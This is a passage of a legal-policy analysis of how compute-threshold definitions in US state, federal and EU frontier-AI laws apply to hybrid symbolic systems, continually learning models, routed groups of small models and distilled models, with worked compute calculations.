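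Recital 97's example of a user interface gives some support to the broader reading, because an interface only passes an answer along, whereas the library supplies much of its content. But the Commission's guidelines describe training mostly as parameter updates and calculations by neural networks, which favours the narrower reading. The choice of reading would also affect any attempt to designate the model because of its capabilities. If the Commission tested the network without its library, it would find a weak model, although customers would never use the network alone.

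South Korea's compute test avoids part of this problem because it applies to AI systems. A regulator there would still have to decide whether building the library counted as training.

### Duties to protect model weights

Several duties in the American texts concern model weights, because anyone who copies a language model's weights gets nearly all its abilities. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they protect unpublished weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. Unauthorized access to the weights is also a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 72 hours. California's similar category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury.

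These duties would protect the wrong part of the problem solver, even if the law treated the whole system as a frontier model. Suppose a thief copies the library, which includes programs for attacking computer networks, and runs it with a free neural network from the internet. The thief would then have most of the system's ability, but the theft wouldn't be an incident involving model weights, because the library's programs aren't numerical parameters. If the thief took only the system's own neural network, the FRONTIER Act would require a report, although that network can do little without the library.

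An attacker could also change the system's behaviour by adding a malicious program to the library, without changing any weights. The other kinds of reportable incident, such as loss of control or actual harm, might apply later, but too late to prevent the damage. A careful developer would protect the library anyway as a trade secret. The developer could inspect it more easily than a network, because people can read and test a program, and delete it if it is dangerous, but can't read an ability directly from a list of weights.

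The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers have the same weakness. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would automatically extend to any model made by modifying the original's weights, and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. If the developer moved the library to a new system with an unrelated network, neither extension would clearly apply, because the new network might use the library's programs without having trained on them. The Secretary could name the new system in another order, but only if it was itself a frontier model.

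### Do hybrids contain a covered model anyway?

These gaps may hardly matter if most neurosymbolic systems contain a large language model that the laws already cover. The provers that connect a general-purpose model to Lean are good evidence that most will. A language model that took more than 10^26 operations to develop remains a frontier model whatever tools surround it. Its developer should also consider those tools, because California's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "combination with other software".

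How far this coverage extends depends on what the language model contributes. Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act excludes harm to which a frontier model did not materially contribute. A model that proposes the steps of a cyberattack clearly contributes, but one that only translates a user's request into a formal problem for the engine and library to solve might not. The June draft has no such exclusion. In either case, the duties belong to the language model's developer, so a different company that built the library might have none.

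Some hybrids contain no model above the American threshold. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes DeepSeek-Prover-V2, in which the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 splits a theorem into smaller goals and a prover with 7 billion parameters solves them. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is about 3% of the American threshold and a third of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A system can also use a frontier model's architecture without containing a frontier model, since a developer can train a small network of the same design from scratch.

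A developer could also use a frontier model to build a hybrid but leave the model out of the product. For instance, the frontier model might write the library's programs, and a small network would then choose among them. The product would keep much of what the frontier model had contributed. The frontier model's work might not count under the EU's rule on private synthetic data, because a provider could argue that programs in a library aren't training data.

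The silver-medal geometry solver had no neural network for the laws to cover. But geometry is a small field with well-understood rules, so this result doesn't show that a symbolic system could be equally good at chemistry or hacking. For now, a hybrid that is capable and general enough to be dangerous probably contains a large language model. That could change if developers got the same abilities from a small network and a large library.

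## What happens when a system keeps learning after release?

Continual learning means that a system keeps changing its own parameters after release, as it gets new data or feedback. Most language models don't do this, although they can seem to. Suppose a shop stops selling a product and has to update its AI assistant. The shop can add the fact to the assistant's instructions, save it in a file of notes, or let the assistant search a stock list before answering. None of these methods changes the parameters, so the assistant loses the information if somebody deletes the text. A system that learns continually would adjust its parameters until it gave the right answer without looking anything up.

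Of these methods, only adjusting the weights is clearly training, and the compute it uses adds to the training total. Reading notes and searching documents use inference compute, which doesn't count toward any of the thresholds. The definitions allow for some further training after release, but they have no rule for training that never ends.

### How models learn after release

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes every method of continual learning with one formula:

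θₖ = Uₖ(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ)

Here θₖ₋₁ is the system after the previous stage, Dₖ is the new data, and Uₖ is the procedure that turns the old system into the new one, whether by changing weights, rewriting a prompt or adding to an external memory. Because Uₖ covers all of these, the researchers could compare eight very different methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

Self-distillation is one method that changes a model's weights. The new version learns from new examples, but training also pulls its answers towards those of the previous version, called the teacher, so it changes less than it otherwise would. Another method is online reinforcement learning, in which a program scores several of the model's own answers to each question.

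In the first experiment, the model learned software tool use, company finance questions, and biology one after another, with 500 training examples for each. Only self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. A method that repeatedly rewrote the prompt without changing the weights improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain when it moved on to biology.

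The second experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The model had to replace outdated answers while keeping facts that were still true. Reinforcement learning adapted best, though noisy scores could easily push it toward wrong answers. The distillation methods did poorly at replacing outdated facts, probably because the teacher model's knowledge was also outdated.

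Other researchers are working on learning during everyday use. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that trains a deployed model on feedback about its predictions, mixed with stored experiences from earlier work. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a paper of the same name by Jiajun Fan and colleagues. Their language model has 27 billion parameters and selects which ones to change. The researchers tested it by giving it a damaged version of itself to repair, and larger models did better at this. Other kinds of model can also keep learning. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model that adjusts while it plans, for example when an object a robot encounters is lighter than predicted.

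Commercial providers update deployed language models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026).

### Forgetting and lost plasticity

The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model already knew. Researchers measure it by retesting the model on an old task after it has learned new ones. If a model scores 70% on finance just after learning it and 50% after learning the last task, it has lost 20 percentage points.

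*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen3 models learned twenty facts one after another. Varied training examples helped the models apply a new fact to unfamiliar questions more than strict repetition did. Some facts still affected the probabilities a model gave to possible answers after it had stopped using them correctly, so a failed test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. The paper also cites earlier findings that a model forgets more the further an update moves it.

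Small updates protect old knowledge, but a model that changes too little can't learn much. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between stability and plasticity, the capacity to learn new things. Networks can also lose plasticity after long training on a series of tasks, and then they learn new ones more slowly or less well.

Narrow systems can already benefit from continual learning despite these problems. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning produced cost-related indicators more than 40% lower than the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. The frontier laws wouldn't cover such a system however long it learned, because it does only one kind of job.

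### How compute builds up

The laws become harder to apply when the system is a general-purpose language model. Suppose a developer trains one with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10^25 operations, which is 60% of the American threshold.

After release, the developer updates the model every day with 2 × 10^23 operations, which would take about 4,700 H100 chips running around the clock at 50% utilisation. In another version of the example, the developer makes no central updates. Each of 1,000 customers has a separate copy that learns from that customer's work, using 10^21 operations a day, which would take about 23 chips at the same utilisation.

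| What counts as the model | Operations added per day | Time to reach 10^26 | Total after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central model | 2 × 10^23 | 200 days | 1.33 × 10^26 |
| All 1,000 copies together | 10^24 | 40 days | 4.25 × 10^26 |
| One copy | 10^21 | 40,000 days (about 110 years) | 6.04 × 10^25 |

The central model is the simplest case. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The earlier compute counts whether each day's version is a new model or the same one. Since the threshold is "greater than" 10^26, the model passes it on day 201.

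The word "any" suggests that fine-tuning counts toward the threshold even if it is not material. A developer could object that "other" implies that only material fine-tuning counts, and that no single update is material because each uses a third of one percent of the original compute. But that reading would let a developer avoid the threshold by dividing one long training run into small pieces.

### Which copy is the model?

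The 1,000 customer copies start with identical weights and then diverge. After a year, a hospital's copy might have learned the hospital's record-keeping system, and an engineering firm's copy the firm's design rules. Adding up the compute for all the copies gives a total that no single copy was trained with, and the hospital's copy gains no abilities from what the engineering firm's copy learns.

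The California definition refers to "a foundation model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which fits one set of weights better than a family of them. On this reading, each copy is a separate model with its own total, and none would pass the threshold within a century. A regulator could argue for adding the copies' totals together because the developer sells them as one product under one name. The definition covers models rather than products, but that argument has some force if the copies differ only slightly.

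The answer changes if the developer combines what the copies have learned. Suppose software averages the weights of all 1,000 copies each night and sends the result back to every customer. One set of weights then reflects all the training, so it makes sense to add up the compute used to train every copy. The European Commission's guidelines explicitly require this for models made by merging or averaging weights. The state laws don't mention merging, but "computing for the original training run" and later modifications would most naturally include it. The merged model would pass 10^26 operations after 40 days.

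Some methods change weights only temporarily. In-place test-time training, one of the eight methods in the Qwen comparison, adjusts the model to each input and resets it before the next. A popular service could use 10^26 operations for such adjustments without permanently changing the model. These adjustments are closer to inference than to training, since no later user gets a better-trained model, though a literal reader might count them as training because they alter parameters.

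### Who is doing the training?

The state laws add up modifications "the developer applies", so it matters who trains a customer's copy. If the copy runs on the developer's servers and the developer's software controls when it is updated and on what data, the developer is applying the modifications. If a customer downloads the weights and runs its own training program, the customer is applying them.

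Many cases fall between these. A customer might choose the data and start the training while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. The state laws contain no rule for this. The European guidelines recommend deciding case by case and say that control over the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online interface. That factor would usually point to the original developer as the responsible party.

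The American threshold is unlikely to make customers frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models aren't frontier developers in New York. A customer whose copy keeps learning does somewhat more than use it, but the customer's own 10^21 operations a day are far too few to make it a frontier developer.

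### When does the law start to apply?

In California and New York, the computing power that a developer "intends to use" also matters, so the state laws could affect a developer before the 200 days have passed. A developer that planned a full year of daily updates from the beginning intended to use 1.33 × 10^26 operations. It was therefore arguably a frontier developer from the first day of the original training run, even though the model it released was still below the threshold.

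Budgeting for updates one month at a time could delay this, because the developer would never plan more than 6 × 10^24 operations ahead. After 180 days its total would be 9.6 × 10^25, still under the threshold, and the next month's plan would take it over. Two companies could therefore train identical models in identical ways but become frontier developers many months apart because one planned further ahead. An outsider would find it hard to check how far ahead each company had planned. The starting date is even less certain in Illinois, where the definition doesn't mention intended computing power.

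Read very literally, the duty to publish a transparency report might never apply to a model that becomes a frontier model after release. A frontier developer must publish the report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". On day 201, the model has been on sale for months, so it is hardly new. It also isn't a modified version of an existing frontier model, because it wasn't a frontier model the day before.

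The better reading is that the developer deploys a new frontier model when it first makes weights above the threshold available to customers, which happens on day 201 in the example. Duties that don't depend on a new release, such as reporting critical safety incidents, apply in any case.

### One model for life in the EU

The European guidelines, by contrast, treat all of a provider's work on a model, before and after release, as part of a single lifecycle. Orrick points out that this work never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

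The provider's duties continue throughout the model's lifecycle. It must keep the technical documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy to new training data. If the model is in the systemic-risk category, the provider must also assess and reduce risks continuously, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions. These duties suit a model that changes every day fairly well, because they don't depend on identifying when it became a different model.

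The example model is presumed to pose systemic risk before release because its 6 × 10^25 operations are six times the European threshold. Continual learning could change the classification of a smaller model. If the provider used 6 × 10^24 operations before release and 2 × 10^22 a day afterwards, the total would pass 10^25 after 200 days. Under the guidelines, providers who start below the threshold should monitor their compute over the entire lifecycle so that they can notify the Commission in time.

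A provider could argue that learning after release doesn't count, because under Recital 111 of the AI Act, cumulative compute includes activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". The Commission would reply that the recital only gives examples of what to include, and that the general rule in its guidelines has no such cut-off. A court would have to settle the question.

Continual learning also makes an exemption less secure. If the Commission accepts that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, the provider must notify the Commission again when any of the facts behind that decision changes substantially. A provider that obtained an exemption with test results from March might have to notify the Commission again in September because the model has become more capable.

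### The one-third rule

Different rules apply when another company trains the model further. Under the guidelines, that company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is training that uses a third of the original training compute, which for the example model is 2 × 10^25 operations.

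A customer whose copy learns with 10^21 operations a day would need about 55 years to reach this level. A company that trained its copy as intensively as the developer trains the central model would reach it in 100 days. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the 10^25 threshold instead, because the original model is in the systemic-risk category. A copy learning with 10^21 operations a day would take about nine years to reach that lower threshold.

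These figures assume that the daily updates are counted together. The guidelines refer to "the modification" but don't specify whether a year of daily learning is one modification or 365. If each update counted separately, a company could replace nearly everything a model had learned and never become its provider. Counting them together better fits the rule's purpose, which is to identify models that have changed a great deal.

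If a company does cross the line, its documentation need only cover the modification, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the modified one is presumed to belong there too, and the company takes on the heavier duties for it.

The Commission justifies the level partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is plausible when a customer fine-tunes a model once on legal documents, but much less so when 1,000 copies learn every day from private data the provider never sees.

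### Can gradual change trigger new duties?

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. In Illinois, large developers' duty to file these reports begins on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. None of the three laws defines "substantially modified", as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes for Illinois. Instead, a large developer must describe in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same wording as the other two laws.

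Whether a model that keeps learning has changed substantially depends on which versions the developer compares. Suppose the developer's framework treats a rise of five points on a test of hacking skill as substantial, and the model improves by a tenth of a point each day. The model never changes substantially if each version is compared with the previous day's, but it does so every 50 days if compared with the version in the last transparency report.

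Comparing the current model with the one described in the last report is the sensible choice, because the report is supposed to tell the public about the model people are using. But the statutes don't require that comparison. A large developer must follow its own framework, so a promise in the framework to make that comparison would be enforceable, but so would a weaker rule. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't need a framework and could decide each time which comparison to make.

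The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill introduced in July 2026, would leave less to developers. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days after enactment to issue criteria for substantial modifications. The bill's own definition fits continual learning poorly, though, because it depends on how a developer deploys a model. It gives "enabling a new fine-tuning capability" as an example, so a developer would probably have to report switching on continual learning but might not have to report the learning that followed, even if that learning changed the model far more.

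Even with frequent reports, safety tests would still take time and apply only to the weights tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is "loss of certification". Benchmark results, testers' attempts to make the model misbehave, and outside approvals all refer to one particular set of weights. The paper presents a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays unchanged, but that would not make the old safety results valid for the model's new behaviour.

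A developer can make the problem manageable by collecting updates, then testing and releasing them together each month. This gives up some of the benefit of learning immediately. It also doesn't help with customer copies, since the developer would have to test 1,000 different models every month.

### When compute and ability move apart

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold, and then uses another 10^22 a day to update it with new prices, sports results and the names of newly elected officials. On day 101 it becomes a frontier model in all three states, although it is no better at hacking or chemistry than it was at release. The laws are over-inclusive in this case if the original model didn't pose a catastrophic risk.

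A model's total training compute can rise even while its ability falls. Many methods prevent forgetting by training the model on old examples along with new ones. If half of each day's compute goes to old examples, half of the increase in the total goes to maintaining abilities the model already had. If the model forgets how to do something, the compute used to learn it still counts, because the state definitions don't subtract any.

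The developer could avoid the threshold with a small engineering change. Instead of building each update on the last, it could return to the original weights every month and train a new update on all the recent news. The compute used for earlier updates would not be part of the current model's history, so the model's total could stay below 10^26 for years. Customers might not notice the difference. One of the methods tested on Qwen3-8B already works somewhat like this, with a fixed main model and a new small component for each stage.

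A compute threshold can be under-inclusive because a system's abilities can change a lot with little additional compute. If a customer's copy of the example model spent a month learning laboratory techniques, the training would use 3 × 10^22 operations, or 0.05% of the original amount. The copy would remain far below the American threshold however dangerous its new skills were. In the Qwen experiment, the model gained almost 40% on finance questions without any weight updates, so its training total wouldn't have changed. That experiment used a small model on an ordinary task, and it doesn't show that people could teach a model to design weapons with as little compute.

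The American duty to report substantial modifications is better suited to this danger for a model already above the threshold, because it doesn't depend on how much compute the modification uses. A developer whose frontier model became much better at hacking after an update that used little compute would have to publish a new report. If a customer made the same change to its own copy, the developer might not know, and the customer would have to report it only if it was also a frontier developer.

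In the EU, the customer would be hundreds of times below the one-third level, but that level is only an indication. The Commission could still decide that the customer had significantly changed the model's systemic risk and had become its provider, but it would first have to find out that one copy among 1,000 had learned something the others hadn't.

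## Would a group of small models be covered when no single one is?

A developer can build a product from many small models instead of one large one. One model might answer legal questions, another write software and a third read medical images, while a simple program chooses among them. As with customer copies that learn separately, the legal result depends on whether the compute thresholds apply to each model or to all the models together.

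### Three ways to combine models

A mixture-of-experts model is a single neural network. Some of its layers contain many alternative sets of parameters, called experts, and a small component sends each token to a few of them. A layer might have 64 experts and use two for each token. The developer trains all 64 and the component that chooses among them in the same run. An expert is a fragment of a network that can't answer a question by itself, and despite the name, it isn't a specialist in a subject like law or chemistry.

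In an ensemble, several complete models answer the same question and a program combines their answers, for example by majority vote. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The gain is smaller if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *OrchSLM* (2026) describes a related trade-off in which adding a model raises the chance that at least one answer is right, but can also add support for wrong answers and make the right one harder to identify.

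In a routed set, a program called a router sends each question to the model most likely to answer it well. The router can be a neural network or a few lines of ordinary code. The router in *Structured Prompt Language* (2026) looks for words such as "debug" or "theorem" and picks a model from a table.

Researchers use terms like "mixture-of-experts" loosely, so a product's label doesn't settle its classification. For example, *ScoutRoute* (2026) has the term in its title but is about choosing among separate language models. It is more useful to ask whether the developer trained the parts together and whether each part works alone.

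### Can small models match a large one?

In *The Avengers*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) combined ten open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used 15 sets of test questions on mathematics, programming, logic, general knowledge and emotion, with 70% of the questions set aside for calibration. A program sorted the calibration questions into 64 clusters by meaning and recorded how well each model did on each cluster. For each remaining question, the program found the nearest cluster and chose the model with the best record there. That model usually answered ten times, and the program took the most common answer.

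The group averaged 70.54 points, against 69.20 for GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's flagship model. The best of the ten models averaged 60.93 by itself. But the calibration questions came from the same 15 sets as the test questions, and using the best small model for each set would have given 69.59. Voting over repeated answers also helped, raising the average outside programming from 59.19 with one answer per question to 66.98. The extra answers use inference compute, which none of the legal thresholds counts.

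*MAESTRO* (Wu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of models on questions about images. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters, the orchestrator, to direct five expert models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. At each step, the orchestrator can give a final answer or send a question to one expert, with a prepared method for that type of problem. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct final answers and penalised it for breaking the required format. The experts' parameters never changed.

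This group averaged 70.1% on ten benchmarks, against 69.3% for GPT-5. When the researchers removed the experts, the group's average fell by 12.1 percentage points, and its score on geometry problems fell from 77.4% to 22.3%. Six of the ten benchmarks came from datasets that also supplied the orchestrator's training examples. On MathVision, a set of hard mathematics problems with pictures, GPT-5 scored 61.5% and the group scored 43.4%.

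The quality of the orchestrator seems to matter more than the size of the models it directs. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found this on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, but tested only Qwen models. Letting small models discuss a question is less promising because, according to *SLM-MUX* (2025), they don't reason well enough to correct one another reliably. The method in *SLM-MUX* instead combines their answers without any exchange of text.

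Commercial routers have performed less well. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings. None did better than a program that chose at random between two well-selected models at the same average cost, and in one setting a router scored 10.5 points worse. The researchers argue that models specialise too little for routers to benefit, because a model that is good at one kind of question is usually good at others. In *Breaking the Tie* (2026), a router for five models beat the best of the five by only 0.97 percentage points.

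Groups of small models can therefore match a particular large model on some tests, but adding models doesn't reliably make a group more capable. Both successful groups were also relatively weak in specialised science. GPT-4.1 beat the ten small models by 62.05 to 55.76 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 88.77 to 73.89 on medical exam questions. GPT-5 beat the other group on questions about microscopy. This weakness matters for the frontier laws because expert-level help with a weapon depends on specialised scientific knowledge. Larger specialist models might do better.

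### Fifty specialists and one network

Suppose a developer trains 50 language models for 50 fields, including chemistry, contract law and network security. Each has 67 billion parameters and is trained from random parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training each one takes 6 × (6.7 × 10^10) × 10^13, or about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training the whole group takes 2 × 10^26. A router sends each question to one specialist. Another developer uses the same number of operations to train a single network with 1.7 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens.

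| Arrangement | Compute per model | American threshold (above 10^26) | European presumption (above 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, including a mixture of experts | 2 × 10^26 | Met | Met |
| 50 specialists, counted separately | 4 × 10^24 | Not met | Not met |
| 50 specialists, counted as one model | 2 × 10^26 | Met | Met |

The single network crosses the American threshold, but the specialists cross it only if the group counts as one model. California and New York define a model broadly, and their definition could include a router and everything it directs. The compute test is harder to apply to a group, because the text reproduced by Counsel Stack refers to "the original training run". The 50 specialists had 50 original runs, perhaps years apart, and nobody trained the group as a whole. A court would therefore probably treat them as 50 models, none of which is a frontier model.

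The argument for counting the specialist models as one is stronger if the developer trains them together, adjusting each based on how well the group answers. Joint training may become more common. A 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* predicts that developers will train agents to work together instead of relying mainly on prompts to coordinate them.

The developer could also copy the specialists' weights into one network. The European Commission's rule for merged weights would then apply, and the combined network would be at 20 times the threshold for the European presumption. The Commission's guidelines have no equivalent rule for separate models behind a router. They use "model" in a "broad sense", but to keep successive stages of one model together rather than to join models that a provider trained independently. South Korea's threshold applies to systems, so it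 would more naturally cover the whole group.

### Narrow parts and a general whole

The descriptive tests also give different results for a specialist and the group. A model trained only on chemistry fails the "broad data set" test on most readings. But there may not be 10 trillion tokens of chemistry text, so the developer would probably start with general text and add chemistry later. The data would then be broad, and other companies could adapt the model to many tasks. The model might still fail the "generality of output" test because the developer designed it for one field.

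The group passes all these tests more easily. Its combined data covers 50 fields, the developer chose those fields so that the product could answer almost anything, and a customer can adapt the specialist closest to a new task. The group is therefore a frontier model if it counts as one model.

In the EU, each specialist probably counts as a general-purpose model, because it generates text and its training used 40 times the indicative 10^23 operations, unless its abilities are very narrow. The Commission's examples of narrow models perform tasks such as transcribing speech. A chemistry model that can explain a reaction, plan an experiment and write analysis software does much more. The developer might therefore have to document 50 general-purpose models, without any presumption that the group poses systemic risk.

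### Who is the developer?

Suppose five companies each train ten of the specialists, and a sixth company adds a router and sells the group. Each of the five has used 4 × 10^25 operations, and the sixth has used almost none. Under California's law, only a company's own computing power counts, so none of the six would be a frontier developer even if a court decided that the group was a frontier model.

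The result could differ under New York's law if the companies planned the group together. The amended act from the New York State Senate defines "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". Five companies that agreed to divide up the fields might be one person under this definition, with a combined 2 × 10^26 operations. If the sixth company just downloaded models the others had published, it would be hard to say that the companies acted in concert. California's definitions have no such clause. California adds up the revenue of affiliated companies for its $500 million test, but its compute test doesn't mention affiliates.

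Under the European guidelines, when a consortium has a model developed for it and places the model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but sometimes the consortium itself. A company that pays someone else to develop a model and markets it under its own name is the provider. If the sixth company only connects models that are already on the market, the developers of those models remain their providers, and the sixth company may be the provider of the AI system. Its duties then depend on the rules for systems, not those for general-purpose models.

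A group may also contain models that are above the threshold. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes language models trained to direct a team of more powerful frontier models. The frontier models would stay covered, as they would inside a neurosymbolic system, but a company that trained only the directing model would be covered only if it met the compute test itself.

### The case against adding compute across models

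A legislature could count the combined compute of all the models in a product. This would cover the 50 specialists, but also a great deal of ordinary software. A program with a keyword router could cross the threshold because of the models in its table, even though its author trained nothing. If every model in the table took 4 × 10^24 operations, 25 of them would total exactly 10^26, and adding one more, which might only translate recipes, would put the program over the threshold. One of the commercial routers that Wang and colleagues tested spreads similar questions over dozens of models.

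Adding up the models' training compute can also count the same work many times. Suppose a developer trains one base model with 3.9 × 10^24 operations and makes 50 specialists from it, using another 10^23 for each. Each specialist's training totals 4 × 10^24 operations, so the sum for all 50 is 2 × 10^26. But that sum counts the base model 50 times, and the developer used only 8.9 × 10^24. An accurate rule would have to trace which models share a base model.

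A regulator would struggle to verify the total. Heim and Koessler's argument that cloud companies can confirm how many chips a developer used applies best to one company's large training run. The models in a routed set may come from many companies and countries, and some developers don't publish how much compute they used. The total would also change whenever the seller added or removed a model. A small company that assembled such a product might be unable to work out its legal status.

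Finally, the total compute used to train a group of models is poor evidence of what the group can do. The scaling laws that justify compute thresholds describe how a single model's performance changes with training compute. They don't predict how 50 finished models will perform behind a router. Zhang and colleagues found that their group matched GPT-4.1 with three models and stopped improving much after about ten, although each further model would have increased the total compute.

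A rule that covered only models trained together for one product would avoid most of these problems. It would leave out the 50 specialists, since their developer trained them separately, even if they were as capable as the single network.

### Distilled models

A small model can also owe much of its ability to a large one that isn't in the product at all. In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher first answers a large number of questions. If the developer can see the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token, training can minimise:

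loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. If the teacher is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 3%, the student learns from both probabilities. A developer who can see only the teacher's text trains the student on that text.

Suppose the large network described above generates 1 trillion tokens of answers, and a student model with 20 billion parameters is trained on them. Generating the answers takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 3.4 × 10^24 operations in total. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^23, about a thousandth of the American threshold. Under the European guidelines, the provider counts both figures if the answers are private, for a total of about 3.5 × 10^24. It does not have to count the 2 × 10^26 operations used to train the large network.

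New York's original RAISE Act had a clause for such models. Under the text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a distilled model was a frontier model if it met three conditions:

- The teacher had used more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million.
- The developer had used the teacher or its outputs, through supervised learning, to train a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities".
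- The smaller model's own compute cost was more than $5 million.

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. At that rate, $5 million would buy about 7 × 10^24 operations. The student in the example would cost about $84,000 to train, so the clause would not have covered it. The clause also would not have covered the 50 specialists if the developer had distilled them from a frontier model, because each would cost about $2.8 million. It is also unclear whether a specialist that matched its teacher only in chemistry would have had "similar or equivalent capabilities".

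The clause was also narrower than it looked because the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on training such models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model could have made a frontier model without being a large developer. The clause therefore mattered mainly for the smaller models of companies that also trained very large ones.

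The March 2026 amendments removed the clause when they adopted California's definitions, Cooley notes. When Governor Hochul signed the original act, she criticized the bill as a whole, writing that it would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Without the clause, a small model's classification can depend on how the developer made it. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* lists distillation alongside pruning, which removes parts of an existing network. A pruned model is a modified version of the original, so the original's training compute should count. In distillation, a student trained from random parameters is a new network, so its teacher's compute probably doesn't count. Two small models with the same abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

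The European guidelines leave some doubt about how to classify a student model that a provider distils from one of its own models. They mention distillation as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and they treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle. On that reading, the student might be a later stage of the teacher and stay in the systemic-risk category. But the guidelines also say that a teacher's training need not count, even when the teacher and student are the same model. This would make little sense if the student always inherited the teacher's classification.

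### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this a "compute efficiency gain". If a new method produces an equally capable model with 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^25, the gain is a factor of three.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, cites three that are similar. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about three, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about four.

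The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure. Its author tracked the lowest training compute any model had used to reach each level on an index of model ability, and measured how fast that minimum fell. A subjectively weighted average across levels gave a factor of about 60 per year, and the median was about 16. The method measures how little compute later developers need to match an ability that already exists, and some of them may have matched it by distilling stronger models.

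These rates can be applied to an ability that now takes 10^26 operations. Each of the 50 specialists used a twenty-fifth of that amount.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time until 4 × 10^24 operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.9 years |
| 16 times | 1.2 years |
| 60 times | 9 months |

The calculation assumes that the same gain applies to training runs of every size, which may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a new method might double efficiency in a tiny training run but improve it a thousandfold in a very large one. It cites a 2025 paper that attributes most of the measured progress to a few such methods. A rate estimated from the largest models could therefore be too high for a small specialist model.

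Newer models don't always use more compute either. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. If efficiency keeps improving even at the slowest of these rates, then in about three years one model the size of a single specialist could do what now takes 10^26 operations. The state laws would not cover it, and adding up the compute of a group would not change that, because there would be only one model.

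## Which low-risk systems do the definitions capture?

A frontier AI law can cover low-risk systems for two reasons. A developer may use an enormous amount of compute to train a model for one narrow job, without making it better at anything dangerous. Or a legislature may choose a threshold that only a few models exceed at first, but that many exceed as the industry grows. The generality tests in current laws exclude most narrow models, although video generators are a difficult case. The tests don't exclude the models that exceed the threshold later, because those are as general as the earlier ones.

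### Narrow models under compute-only definitions

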